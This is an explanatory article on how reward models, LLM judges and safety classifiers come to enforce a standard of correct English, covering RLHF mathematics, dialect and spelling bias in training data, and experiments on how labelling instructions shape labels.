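# Whose standard of correctness reward models and automated graders enforce

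## How a grader comes to hold a standard of correctness

An automated grader is a computer system that scores text. Companies that build chatbots use graders during training to separate better answers from worse ones, and after release to catch text that breaks their rules. Testing companies use them to mark essays. The kinds that matter most for chatbots are reward models, large language model (LLM) judges, and classifiers. Reward models learn to score text from people's recorded preferences. LLM judges use the same kind of text-generating system that runs chatbots to evaluate text according to written instructions. Classifiers sort text into categories such as "toxic" and "acceptable".

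Every score a grader gives depends on some view of what good text is. Usually that view is uncontroversial. Nearly everyone, for example, would mark down an answer that says water boils at 50 °C at sea level. But people disagree about dialect, formality and many points of manners, and a grader scores those too. The view behind a score depends on who supplied the examples and who wrote the instructions, and those people may never have made a decision about English.

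### From comparisons to a reward

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT and other large developers adopted. Labellers produce preference data by reading a prompt and two candidate responses and recording which response is better. The standard method, described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), turns those records into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for the outcome of pairwise contests.

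Suppose each response has a hidden strength $p$, a positive number. The chance that a labeller picks response A over response B is A's share of the total:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Now write each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and call $r$ the reward. A line of algebra gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, by 2 an 88% chance, and by 3 a 95% chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of them, and a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

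To build the reward model, developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. For each pair in the preference data they compute a loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when the model's scores disagree with the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, and the reward model could then score responses that no labeller had read.

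The loss uses only which response in each pair won. It has no term for the labeller's reason, and most developers also discard the strength of the preference. A labeller who picked a response because its chemistry was right and one who picked it because it sounded educated leave identical records. If responses in standard English win more often, for whatever reason, a model that gives extra reward to standard forms may predict the labellers' choices better, and training will push it to do so. Hiring more labellers does not fix this by itself because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference".

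With the reward model in place, the developer turns to the chatbot. The chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Without a brake, this process can drag the chatbot toward odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

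In this expression, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same chatbot before this stage. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to responses. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the chatbot closer to where it began, leaving less room to increase reward.

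A slight preference among labellers can become a near-uniform habit in the chatbot. The objective has an exact solution, in which the odds of response A against response B equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. Suppose two wordings of one answer are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 60% of labellers would pick the higher-scoring wording. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution favours it by 55 to 1. Real training stops short of the exact solution, so this figure is only an illustration.

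Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, most often with a method called direct preference optimization. The result still depends on which responses the labellers preferred.

### Judges, rubrics and classifiers

Human comparisons cost money, and many developers now get the comparison from a language model instead. Lambert reproduces an early and influential prompt for such an LLM judge, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the judge to choose impartially between two assistants' answers, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregarding the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation and then outputs A, B or a tie. Neither list of factors includes dialect. The judge's treatment of an answer in dialect therefore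 depends on an unwritten standard acquired in its own training, which for many chat models included RLHF.

For arithmetic, a program can check the answer. Advice or an essay allows no single check of that sort, as *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes, and so developers often give the judge a rubric, meaning a list of criteria with weights. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the arithmetic. The judge returns true or false ($z_k$) on each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, and the reward is

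$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The rubric score is the total weight of the criteria that the judge marked true, divided by the total of the positive weights. A criterion that describes a fault can carry a negative weight. Suppose a rubric for a science answer gives 5 points for the right cause, 3 for an explanation of the mechanism and 2 for correct English. An answer that meets the first two criteria and fails the third scores 0.8. The rubric shows that correct English is worth a fifth of the score, but the judge still decides what counts as correct English. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rewards of this kind as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable, which seems right. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists overlapping criteria among the common faults of rubrics. A rubric that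 asks for both "correct grammar" and "professional tone", for example, could penalize an answer twice for the same verb.

A safety classifier usually scores one text at a time. Developers collect examples, have people label each one (as hateful or not, say), and train a model to output the probability that a new text belongs in the category. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the text or sends it for review. The standard may well be written down. Social media companies have lengthy content policies, and Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that these companies need labels that follow the policy. The paper also counts hate speech among the tasks on which people hold "diverse valid beliefs" about the right label. A classifier trained to follow one policy applies one of those beliefs to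 everybody.

### Dialect and the standard variety

Linguists use "dialect" for any set of language features that the people of a region or a social group share, though outside linguistics the word tends to suggest something rustic or faulty. The textbook chapter *Things linguists know about language* explains that everyone who speaks a language therefore speaks a dialect of it, including newsreaders. "Variety" is a more neutral word for much the same thing.

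A standard variety is the form of a language that schools, publishers and officials treat as correct. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, compares standardizing a language with standardizing weights and measures or electrical plugs. The aim is uniformity, so where English offers both *you were* and *you was*, the standard admits only one. Either would serve that aim, but in practice authority and prestige decide which is chosen. Milroy argues that prestige belongs first to speakers and only then to their ways of speaking. Standards tend to come from people who communicate widely for a living, such as lawyers, journalists and business people, more than from aristocrats.

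A standard can still be useful. Milroy says that people understand standard varieties far more widely than local dialects, and that a society that depends on a lot of communication needs a nearly uniform variety. That is a decent argument for a grader that enforces standard English.

Linguists mostly take a descriptive stance toward usage, working out the rules from how people speak and write, rather than a prescriptive one, which lays down how people ought to. (Röttger and colleagues borrow the two words for two ways of instructing labellers.) The two stances are easy to mix up in practice. In *The standard language myth*, the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green looks at how Merriam-Webster chose pronunciations for the 1993 edition of its dictionary. Its pronunciation editor told the press that "usage dictates acceptability," but the editor took that usage from news, talk shows and interviews, and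 the dictionary's preface names politicians, professors, doctors and journalists among the educated speakers it drew on. Choosing whose speech to describe was itself prescriptive. Preference data has the same weakness, because even an accurate record of what labellers preferred depends on which labellers someone chose.

Descriptive work shows that African American English (AAE), a variety that many Black Americans speak, has its own grammatical rules. Many people who don't speak it hear it as Standard American English (SAE), the standard variety in the United States, with mistakes added. Pullum's *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* rebuts that view by examining the verb *be*.

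| Feature | AAE | SAE counterpart | Where AAE grammar draws a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of the copula (the linking verb *be*) | She a teacher. | She is a teacher. | *I'm* keeps its verb: *I a teacher* is not AAE |
| Habitual *be* | Sue be singing. | Sue usually sings. | Cannot mean that Sue is singing at this moment |

AAE speakers may omit the copula only under narrow conditions. Pullum lists ten circumstances in which it stays, including the past tense (*I was cool*) and the end of a phrase, as in *Couldn't nobody say what color he is* (nobody could say what color he is). Dropping that final *is* would be a mistake in AAE. SAE speakers follow a similar but milder rule when they shorten *he is my brother* to *he's my brother*, and Russian, Hungarian and Arabic all have rules for omitting the copula.

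Habitual *be* marks something that happens from time to time, so *Sue be singing* can be true while Sue is asleep. SAE has no verb form reserved for this meaning and often adds a word such as *usually*. The restrictions on habitual *be* are too fine to be the result of carelessness. In APiCS Online's *African American English*, a survey of the variety's grammar, *Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands* is a normal sentence about churches in general. The same sentence about one particular pool is not, because that pool's location is permanent rather than recurring.

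Sociolinguists say so many people hear errors because of standard language ideology. Lippi-Green defines it as "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language", and holds that schools, the media and the courts promote it. Milroy stresses that the bias feels like common sense. In a culture with a standard language, most people think *I seen it* is simply wrong, and some will explain that *seen* is a participle. Milroy calls this explanation a rationalization after the fact, because *I seen it* would be correct if the standard had settled on *seen*. People mistake a rule of their society for a rule of the language itself. They also believe that anyone could learn the correct forms, so they think it fair to hold other forms against a speaker, for example in hiring.

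In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to chatbots. They also write that there is no correct or incorrect way to use English, or any language. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, and the argument does not need it. Pullum's version is more useful for thinking about graders: a sentence is correct or incorrect *in a variety*, and AAE has incorrect sentences just as SAE does.

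### Errors, varieties and disputed norms

A reader can object to a text for at least three reasons, and a single score does not show which of them lowered it.

Sometimes the text contains a plain error, such as a wrong boiling point, *teh* for *the*, or *I'm the one whom loves you*, which no group of English speakers accepts. The writer would fix the error if they noticed it.

A text sometimes follows a different grammar from its reader's, even when both use standard English. Pullum's example is *a man who everyone seems to think will one day be king*, which can also be written with *whom*. Dickens's usage points to *who*, and Shakespeare's and Darwin's to *whom*. Each usage follows its own consistent rule, so it would be absurd to call any of these writers ignorant of English.

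Sometimes the text breaks a social norm that people dispute. People can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether a chatbot should swear back at a user who swears, or whether it is rude to correct a stranger without softening it first.

Standards of dialect and manners are both disputed, but in different ways. Linguists broadly agree on the grammar of AAE, but people disagree about when a writer should use the standard variety. For manners, there may be no settled body of knowledge to consult.

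Whether a penalty for dialect is fair depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a student explains in AAE why ice floats: "Ice float because the molecules farther apart, so ice less dense than the water." A chemistry teacher should give this full marks as a short answer because it states the cause and the mechanism. If the exercise was to write the explanation in standard written English, three forms need correcting: *float* should be *floats*, *the molecules farther apart* needs *are*, and *ice less dense* needs *is*. The marker can take points off for these without believing that anything is wrong with AAE, because the exercise was to produce a different variety.

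A feature of a text has task relevance if it is part of what the score should measure. Specialists in educational measurement call what a test should measure its construct, and they call score differences that come from anything else construct-irrelevant variance. A chemistry teacher who deducts points for a missing *is* adds this kind of variance to the scores.

Chatbot graders are rarely labelled so clearly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model's score as a proxy for a construct like safety or helpfulness, and helpfulness is broad. It probably includes standard English for a user who wants a cover letter for a bank, but it is hard to see why it would for a user who asks in AAE how to treat a burn. A reward model receives the prompt along with the response, so in principle it can learn to treat the two requests differently, but only from preference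 data in which the labellers did so.

### Testing for a penalty on form

A low score for one answer in dialect is weak evidence that the grader penalizes dialect, since the answer may also be short or wrong. A paired-text test controls for this by grading two versions of each text that say the same thing, one in dialect and one in the standard variety. The score gap is the average difference between the two versions' scores. If the translation changed nothing but the form, the form must account for the gap. But a clumsy translation can lose points for being clumsy.

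A related test measures accuracy. The researcher takes preference data, translates the prompt and both responses into the dialect, and checks whether the grader still ranks the response that people preferred first. The accuracy gap is the difference between varieties in how often it does so. A grader can have one gap without the other. If it took one point off every dialect text, it would have a score gap of one but no accuracy gap, because both responses in each pair would lose the same point. Another grader might give dialect texts the same average score as standard ones but rank the responses in each dialect pair almost at random. Whether a penalty is wrong depends on the task and can't be determined from either gap.

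Raw score gaps are hard to compare across reward models because each model has its own scale. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). If the SAE versions average 2.0, the AAE versions average 1.6, and the scores within each set have a standard deviation of 0.8, then d is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. By Cohen's rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With paired texts, some researchers divide instead by the standard deviation of the pair-by-pair differences, which is often much smaller because a text that scores well in one version tends to score well in the other. If it were 0.4 here, the same data would give a d of 1.0. A "large" d from a paired test can therefore mean a heavy penalty, or a light one that falls on nearly every text.

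## What training data and labellers' instructions treat as good English

Reward models and LLM judges begin as language models. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, the pretraining corpus. They then train it on smaller sets of instructions, conversations and preference data, which is called post-training. Companies such as OpenAI keep much of this material private, but many other collections are public, and researchers can count the kinds of English in them.

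### A filter for quality

Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, and much of the web is boilerplate, computer code or pornography, so developers filter it. OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3, the 2020 model on which it later built InstructGPT, using a classifier that estimated how likely a page was to be of high quality. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that classifier from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. The positive examples were books, Wikipedia articles and web pages that had done well on the forum site Reddit, and the negative examples were a random sample of web pages. The classifier learned a weight for each word or short phrase from these examples, then scored a new page by adding up the weights and converting the total to a probability. A page counted as high quality if its wording resembled that of the chosen sources, so nobody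 had to define good writing.

Gururangan and colleagues then ran their copy on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Larger schools and schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. A school's average score was about 1 percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. All the demographic factors together accounted for 14% of the variation between schools.

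Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The regression on local wealth doesn't control for subject, so part of the link with wealth may come from what the students wrote about rather than how they wrote it.

The scores were also a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the mark did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction.

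### American forms against British ones

Spelling allows a more direct count. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling (*color* and *colour*) and 275 in vocabulary (*elevator* and *lift*). For each pair, a program counts both forms in a dataset and works out the American share:

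$$P_{\text{American}} = \frac{f_{\text{American}}}{f_{\text{American}} + f_{\text{British}}}$$

A dataset with 800 uses of *color* and 200 of *colour* has an American share of 80% for that pair.

American forms were more common than British ones in all six pretraining corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. Averaged over the spelling pairs, the American share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61% to 75%. A list of single words misses differences like *on the weekend* and *at the weekend*, so they also checked how often sequences of two to five words appear in American and British books. By that method, between 72% and 80% of the documents they sampled from each corpus were closer to American than to British usage.

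The same word list gave 28.9 million matches in 21 public post-training datasets, and American forms led in every one.

| Post-training data | Matches | American share |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 datasets | 28,860,119 | 76.17% |
| Preference, reward and safety data (9 datasets) | 4,666,867 | 80.94% |
| Safety-preference data (1 dataset) | 178,469 | 86.86% |

Preference data are heavily American, but not much more so than the rest of the training data. The table gives only thin evidence that English grows more American as training gets closer to the grader. Its last row is a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and one large dataset, Nectar, supplies 44% of the matches in the middle row. Without Nectar, the published counts give that row an American share of about 78%, against 75% for the 12 instruction datasets.

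The method also misclassifies some words. British programmers write *program* too, and Oxford University Press prints *organize*, yet both count as American. *Lift* counts as British even when it is a verb. Nayeem and Rafiei dropped *mail* and *post* from one dataset because *post* there usually meant an online post. Such errors run in both directions and probably can't explain a ratio of three to one. It is harder to say what ratio to expect. The significance tests compare each pretraining corpus with an even split, but the United States has about five times the population of the United Kingdom. Schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia largely follow British conventions, though, so comparing the American and British populations doesn't give the expected ratio either.

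British English makes up only about a quarter of the matches, and stigma can't explain this, because British English has high prestige. It has had authoritative dictionaries since Samuel Johnson's of 1755, governments and courts in many countries use it, and hardly anyone takes *colour* for a sign of poor education. The quantity of American text online is a more likely cause. AAE is both stigmatized and rare in writing, so if it turns out to be scarce in training data, the scarcity alone doesn't prove that anyone judged it to be bad English.

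### How much African American English the data contain

African American English (AAE) is very scarce in pretraining data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining corpora with a classifier trained on tweets to detect wording typical of neighbourhoods with many Black residents. It labelled 0.18% of documents as AAE in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection, and 0.07% in C4, a widely used set of cleaned web pages. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, it labelled 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

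Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did have AAE features were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker, so a model trained on C4 learns its AAE partly from imitations. Some of these texts came from company social media accounts, including one that urged customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below."

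Filtering partly explains the scarcity. The makers of C4 removed every page that contained a word from a block list. By Deas and colleagues' counts, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAE. They also tested 16 newer filters on web text, and 13 gave AAE lower average scores than standard English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a filter modelled on formal writing doesn't always score AAE lower.

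The best evidence on preference data comes from Mire and colleagues, who ran the same classifier on the public data behind 13 reward models. The average AAE score was between 0.05 and 0.08. The scores are probabilities, so an average of 0.06 does not mean that 6% of the text is AAE. Tweets and transcribed speech in AAE averaged 0.39, and standard English translations of those texts averaged 0.19, so the classifier must be responding to topic or informality as well as dialect. Responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that is almost entirely in standard English, averaged 0.06. By this measure, the preference data resemble text with hardly any AAE.

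### What developers ask of labellers

A developer can also set a standard by telling labellers what to look for. OpenAI published part of its instructions for InstructGPT in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It asked labellers to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless. The first example of helpfulness is "Writing in clear language." Others include answering the question the user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it", and remembering that *football* need not mean the American game. The published excerpt contains nothing about grammar, spelling, dialect or formality. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labellers consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The excerpt ends with an instruction to use their "best judgment".

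The instructions leave a lot to the labeller's judgment. A labeller who imagines a good customer assistant will probably imagine someone polite who speaks standard English, though the instructions never ask for that. In one of the appendix's sample prompts, a user asks for "It real bad for I to make do of this" to be put into "Standard American English". Standard grammar is the whole task there but at best a side issue in most other prompts, and the same criterion of "clear language" applies to all of them.

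OpenAI chose its labellers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Seventeen had a university degree, and two identified as Black. The survey had no question about which variety of English they spoke. OpenAI's labellers for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American, so the mix of people behind a company's reward models can change a good deal within two years.

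Newer datasets draw on far more people. More than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a collection of 40,476 comparisons released by the chip company Nvidia (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The instructions set an explicit standard of style for computer code, under which labellers check that a response has enough comments and follows established coding conventions.

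A dataset can draw on a broad pool of labellers and still lose their disagreements. Three to five people rated each HelpSteer3 comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and Nvidia kept only the three ratings closest to one another. Suppose five labellers give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2. The average of all five is 0.2, close to a tie. The three closest ratings are 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and round to 2, so the dataset records that the second response is better and omits the two people who preferred the first. If even the three closest ratings were more than 2 points apart, Nvidia dropped the comparison, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that labellers had missed something. This filtering is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it also removes honest disputes about tone or dialect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge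 that it helps explain the dataset's very high agreement score of 0.89 (where 1 is perfect agreement).

The company that supplies the labellers may also affect their ratings. Labellers from Scale AI, who handled general questions, science and code, mostly gave firm preferences. Labellers from a second company, Translated, who handled languages other than English, gave more ratings near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its workers, openly or not, to be decisive, though the multilingual prompts may just have been easier.

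Two other datasets take opposite approaches to disagreement. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 labellers, all with bachelor's degrees. When two of them disagreed, they had to reach a consensus from written guidelines "rather than personal judgment", and the hardest cases went through several teams to the algorithm developers. This is prescriptive labelling, in which everyone applies one rule, and here the developers made the final decision on what the rule meant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told "we rely on your genuine opinions". This is much closer to descriptive labelling, which asks for each person's own view. A labeller who dislikes slang could mark it down under the descriptive approach, but under the prescriptive one that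 would depend on the guidelines and whoever interprets them.

### Why counting forms can't reveal a reward

A reward model learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair. If both use American spelling, the labeller's choice carries no information about spelling, however many such pairs the dataset contains.

Two datasets of 100 pairs could each contain 160 American responses and 40 British ones. In the first, both responses in every pair follow the same convention. In the second, 40 pairs set an American response against a British one, and the labellers chose the American one every time. A reward model could learn to penalise *colour* from the second dataset but not from the first. An audit would find that both datasets are 80% American. Nayeem and Rafiei do not give separate figures for preferred and rejected responses, so readers can't tell from their count which case applies.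 The problem is more basic for AAE, because preference data contain so little of it that labellers can rarely have compared it with anything.

In that situation, a reward model's treatment of a rare form depends heavily on the language model it is built on. Nayeem and Rafiei tested ten language models on sentences that differed only in one spelling, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". The British version was harder for all ten models to predict, even when both versions broke into the same number of tokens, the word pieces that models read. The models formed five pairs, each with one model before post-training and one after, and the gap was larger after post-training in every pair. The post-trained models differ from the originals in several ways, so the comparison can't identify which part of the training widened the gap. Most chat models also write mainly American English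 when the user doesn't specify a variety. A reward model built on one of these language models might still give *colour* and *color* the same score, and the only way to find out is to have it score both.

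## Experiments on how labelling instructions set the standard

The effect of an instruction is easier to test than the effect of a training corpus, because a researcher can give two groups of labellers the same texts with different questions and compare their answers. Two such experiments found large effects, although neither used preference data or dialect.

### Your own view or a written rule

Röttger and colleagues compared descriptive labelling, in which each person gives their own view, with prescriptive labelling, in which everyone applies one written rule. They recruited 60 people in Britain, randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The tweets came from an older dataset and were hard cases, since the three original labellers had split two to one on each one.

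The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The prescriptive group judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, setting aside their own feelings, and could consult detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

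| Group | What labellers had to go on | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Their own feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The published figures imply that the descriptive group would have agreed about 67% of the time if its members had assigned the same mix of labels at random. They actually agreed 74% of the time, which is only a fifth of the way from 67% to 100%.

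The control group had an official-sounding question and a definition, but its members disagreed about as much as people reporting their feelings, and over much the same posts. So the detailed guidelines probably produced the prescriptive group's agreement, although that group's prompt also asked for "objective judgments" and the control group's did not. The agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were good, since twenty people can apply a bad rule consistently.

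The descriptive labels show which posts people dispute and how opinion divides, and a developer could use them to model the views of different groups. A platform that enforces a single policy needs the prescriptive labels, where disagreement is a sign that an annotator misread the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. The control group's labels are not much use for either purpose, because they combine personal views as if the annotators had all applied the same criterion.

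### Asking for a fact or for a verdict

Applying long guidelines takes time, so a developer might ask labellers only factual questions. If a forum bans obscene language, labellers could report whether each comment contains any, and a program could count every "yes" as a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared this method with asking people directly whether a comment breaks the rule, and found that the factual labels led to harsher verdicts.

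The researchers wrote four rules, each banning three features, and collected 2,000 photos or comments for each rule. Twenty people said which of the three features each item had, without seeing the rule. If a person reported any of them, a program recorded a violation. Twenty others saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

| Domain | Banned features | Extra violations from the feature question |
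|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | Much bare skin; text or images; short shorts or skirts | Under 8 percentage points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscenity | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15–20 points |

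People who answered the feature question also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than people who had seen the rule. The result therefore does not seem to come only from three questions giving a labeller three chances to trigger a violation. Telling people the purpose of the task, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap.

The effect varied a lot between domains. Labellers' verdicts differed significantly between the two questions on 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which at least a fifth of labellers dissented, the share was 63%. Of the four domains, comments are the closest to what a text grader handles, so the effect on such graders could be modest.

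Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation can hurt someone and a wrong description usually doesn't. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, counting people's direct verdicts on the rule as correct. In all four domains, the classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. The results for comments were noisy, and some of the accuracy tests there were not statistically significant. A classifier that is harsher than people isn't necessarily wrong, but a company that trained one on feature labels would be mistaken to say it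 had automated human judgement of its rules.

(Balagopalan and colleagues call their feature question "descriptive", but they don't mean what Röttger and colleagues mean by it. A person who reports that a dog is large is describing the dog. In Röttger's sense, a descriptive label records the labeller's own opinion.)

### What "which response is better?" asks for

Preference data usually come from asking labellers a question like "Which response is better?" The question is descriptive in form, since it invites the labeller's own view. Training then applies the pooled answer as a rule for every user, including those who would have chosen the other response.

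Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, extend Röttger's distinction to data of this kind. They point out that a broad question can come with strict guidelines. One project asked labellers for the best summary of a text but also told them that "Present tense should be preferred". They also found a 2019 paper on training from human preferences that describes evaluating summaries as subjective and, on the same page, calls the resulting disagreement "noise".

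Small changes in wording can alter what the labeller is supposed to do, and Coyne (2026) gives examples in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. "Which best fits company policy?" makes the labeller a stand-in for the developer. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks the labeller to report what the community thinks. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all is more like giving the labeller a vote. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT followed "our preferences", while Anthropic in 2022 mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Yet Coyne argues that InstructGPT's instructions didn't make clear whose idea of harm labellers should apply. If some labellers use their own and others guess at the company's, the data will closely resemble those from Röttger's control group.

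There is some experimental evidence that instructions change which of two options people choose, though it comes from a driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people two short drives and asked which they preferred. A drive with poor decisions can collect more points than one with good decisions. People trained to judge by either points or the quality of the decisions followed that standard closely. Changing only the question also shifted their choices, but less reliably. In a new setting, the effect of training disappeared for one of the standards, possibly because the task was tiring.

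An invented example shows why dialect matters when comparing answers. A user asks why a loaf of bread didn't rise. Answer A is in SAE: "Your yeast is probably too old. Buy a new packet." Answer B is in AAE: "Your yeast probably too old. Put some in warm water with sugar. If it don't foam, the yeast dead." B is more useful because the user can check the yeast before buying more.

Suppose ten labellers state only which answer they prefer. Six choose A, some because it sounds more professional, and four choose B because of the foam test. The majority label is A, with no record of the labellers' reasons.

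Now suppose the labellers are told, "Choose the answer that does more to solve the user's problem. Do not mark down AAE grammar." B should win easily. If they are told instead, "Choose the answer that would look right in a printed cookbook," A should win just as easily. Agreement would be high under either rule, so the developer couldn't use it to decide which rule to adopt.

Finally, suppose the question is "Does the answer contain nonstandard grammar?" All ten labellers say yes for B, and they are right. But their labels don't imply that either answer is better until the developer decides to subtract points for nonstandard grammar. If the question were about "grammatical errors" instead, the labellers would disagree again, because one who knows AAE would say no and one who hears it as broken English would say yes.

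The rule about AAE grammar also shows that "prescriptive" has two separate senses. In linguistics, a prescriptive stance is about how people ought to speak, while a prescriptive labelling instruction is about how labellers should label, and can require them to take a linguist's descriptive stance toward the text. A descriptive instruction, in turn, will collect many prescriptive opinions about grammar if the labellers hold them. A developer who wants a grader to treat AAE as a variety with its own rules may therefore need prescriptive labelling.

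The rule "do not mark down AAE grammar" would still need labellers who know the variety, because someone who doesn't speak AAE may be unable to tell its grammar from a typing mistake. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment on tweets in which prompts that drew labellers' attention to dialect reduced racial bias in the labels but did not eliminate it.

### Objections to rules and to free judgement

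Critics say written rules pass off the rule-writer's values as a neutral procedure. Röttger and colleagues count it as an advantage of written rules that people can read and challenge them. That works only if the developer publishes the rules, and Röttger and colleagues accept that the process of choosing them can leave out marginalized people.

Hate-speech laws differ on whether language, a characteristic close to dialect, can define a protected group. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, note that Belgian criminal law includes it and Dutch law does not. A classifier built to enforce Belgian law would therefore have to consider abuse of people for the language they speak, while one built for Dutch law would not. Khurana and colleagues want rule-writers to decide openly on points such as which groups count as targets and whether the speaker's identity matters,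 and to say which points they have deliberately left to the labeller. They are not looking for one correct definition, and some disagreement will remain, as it does even among criminal courts.

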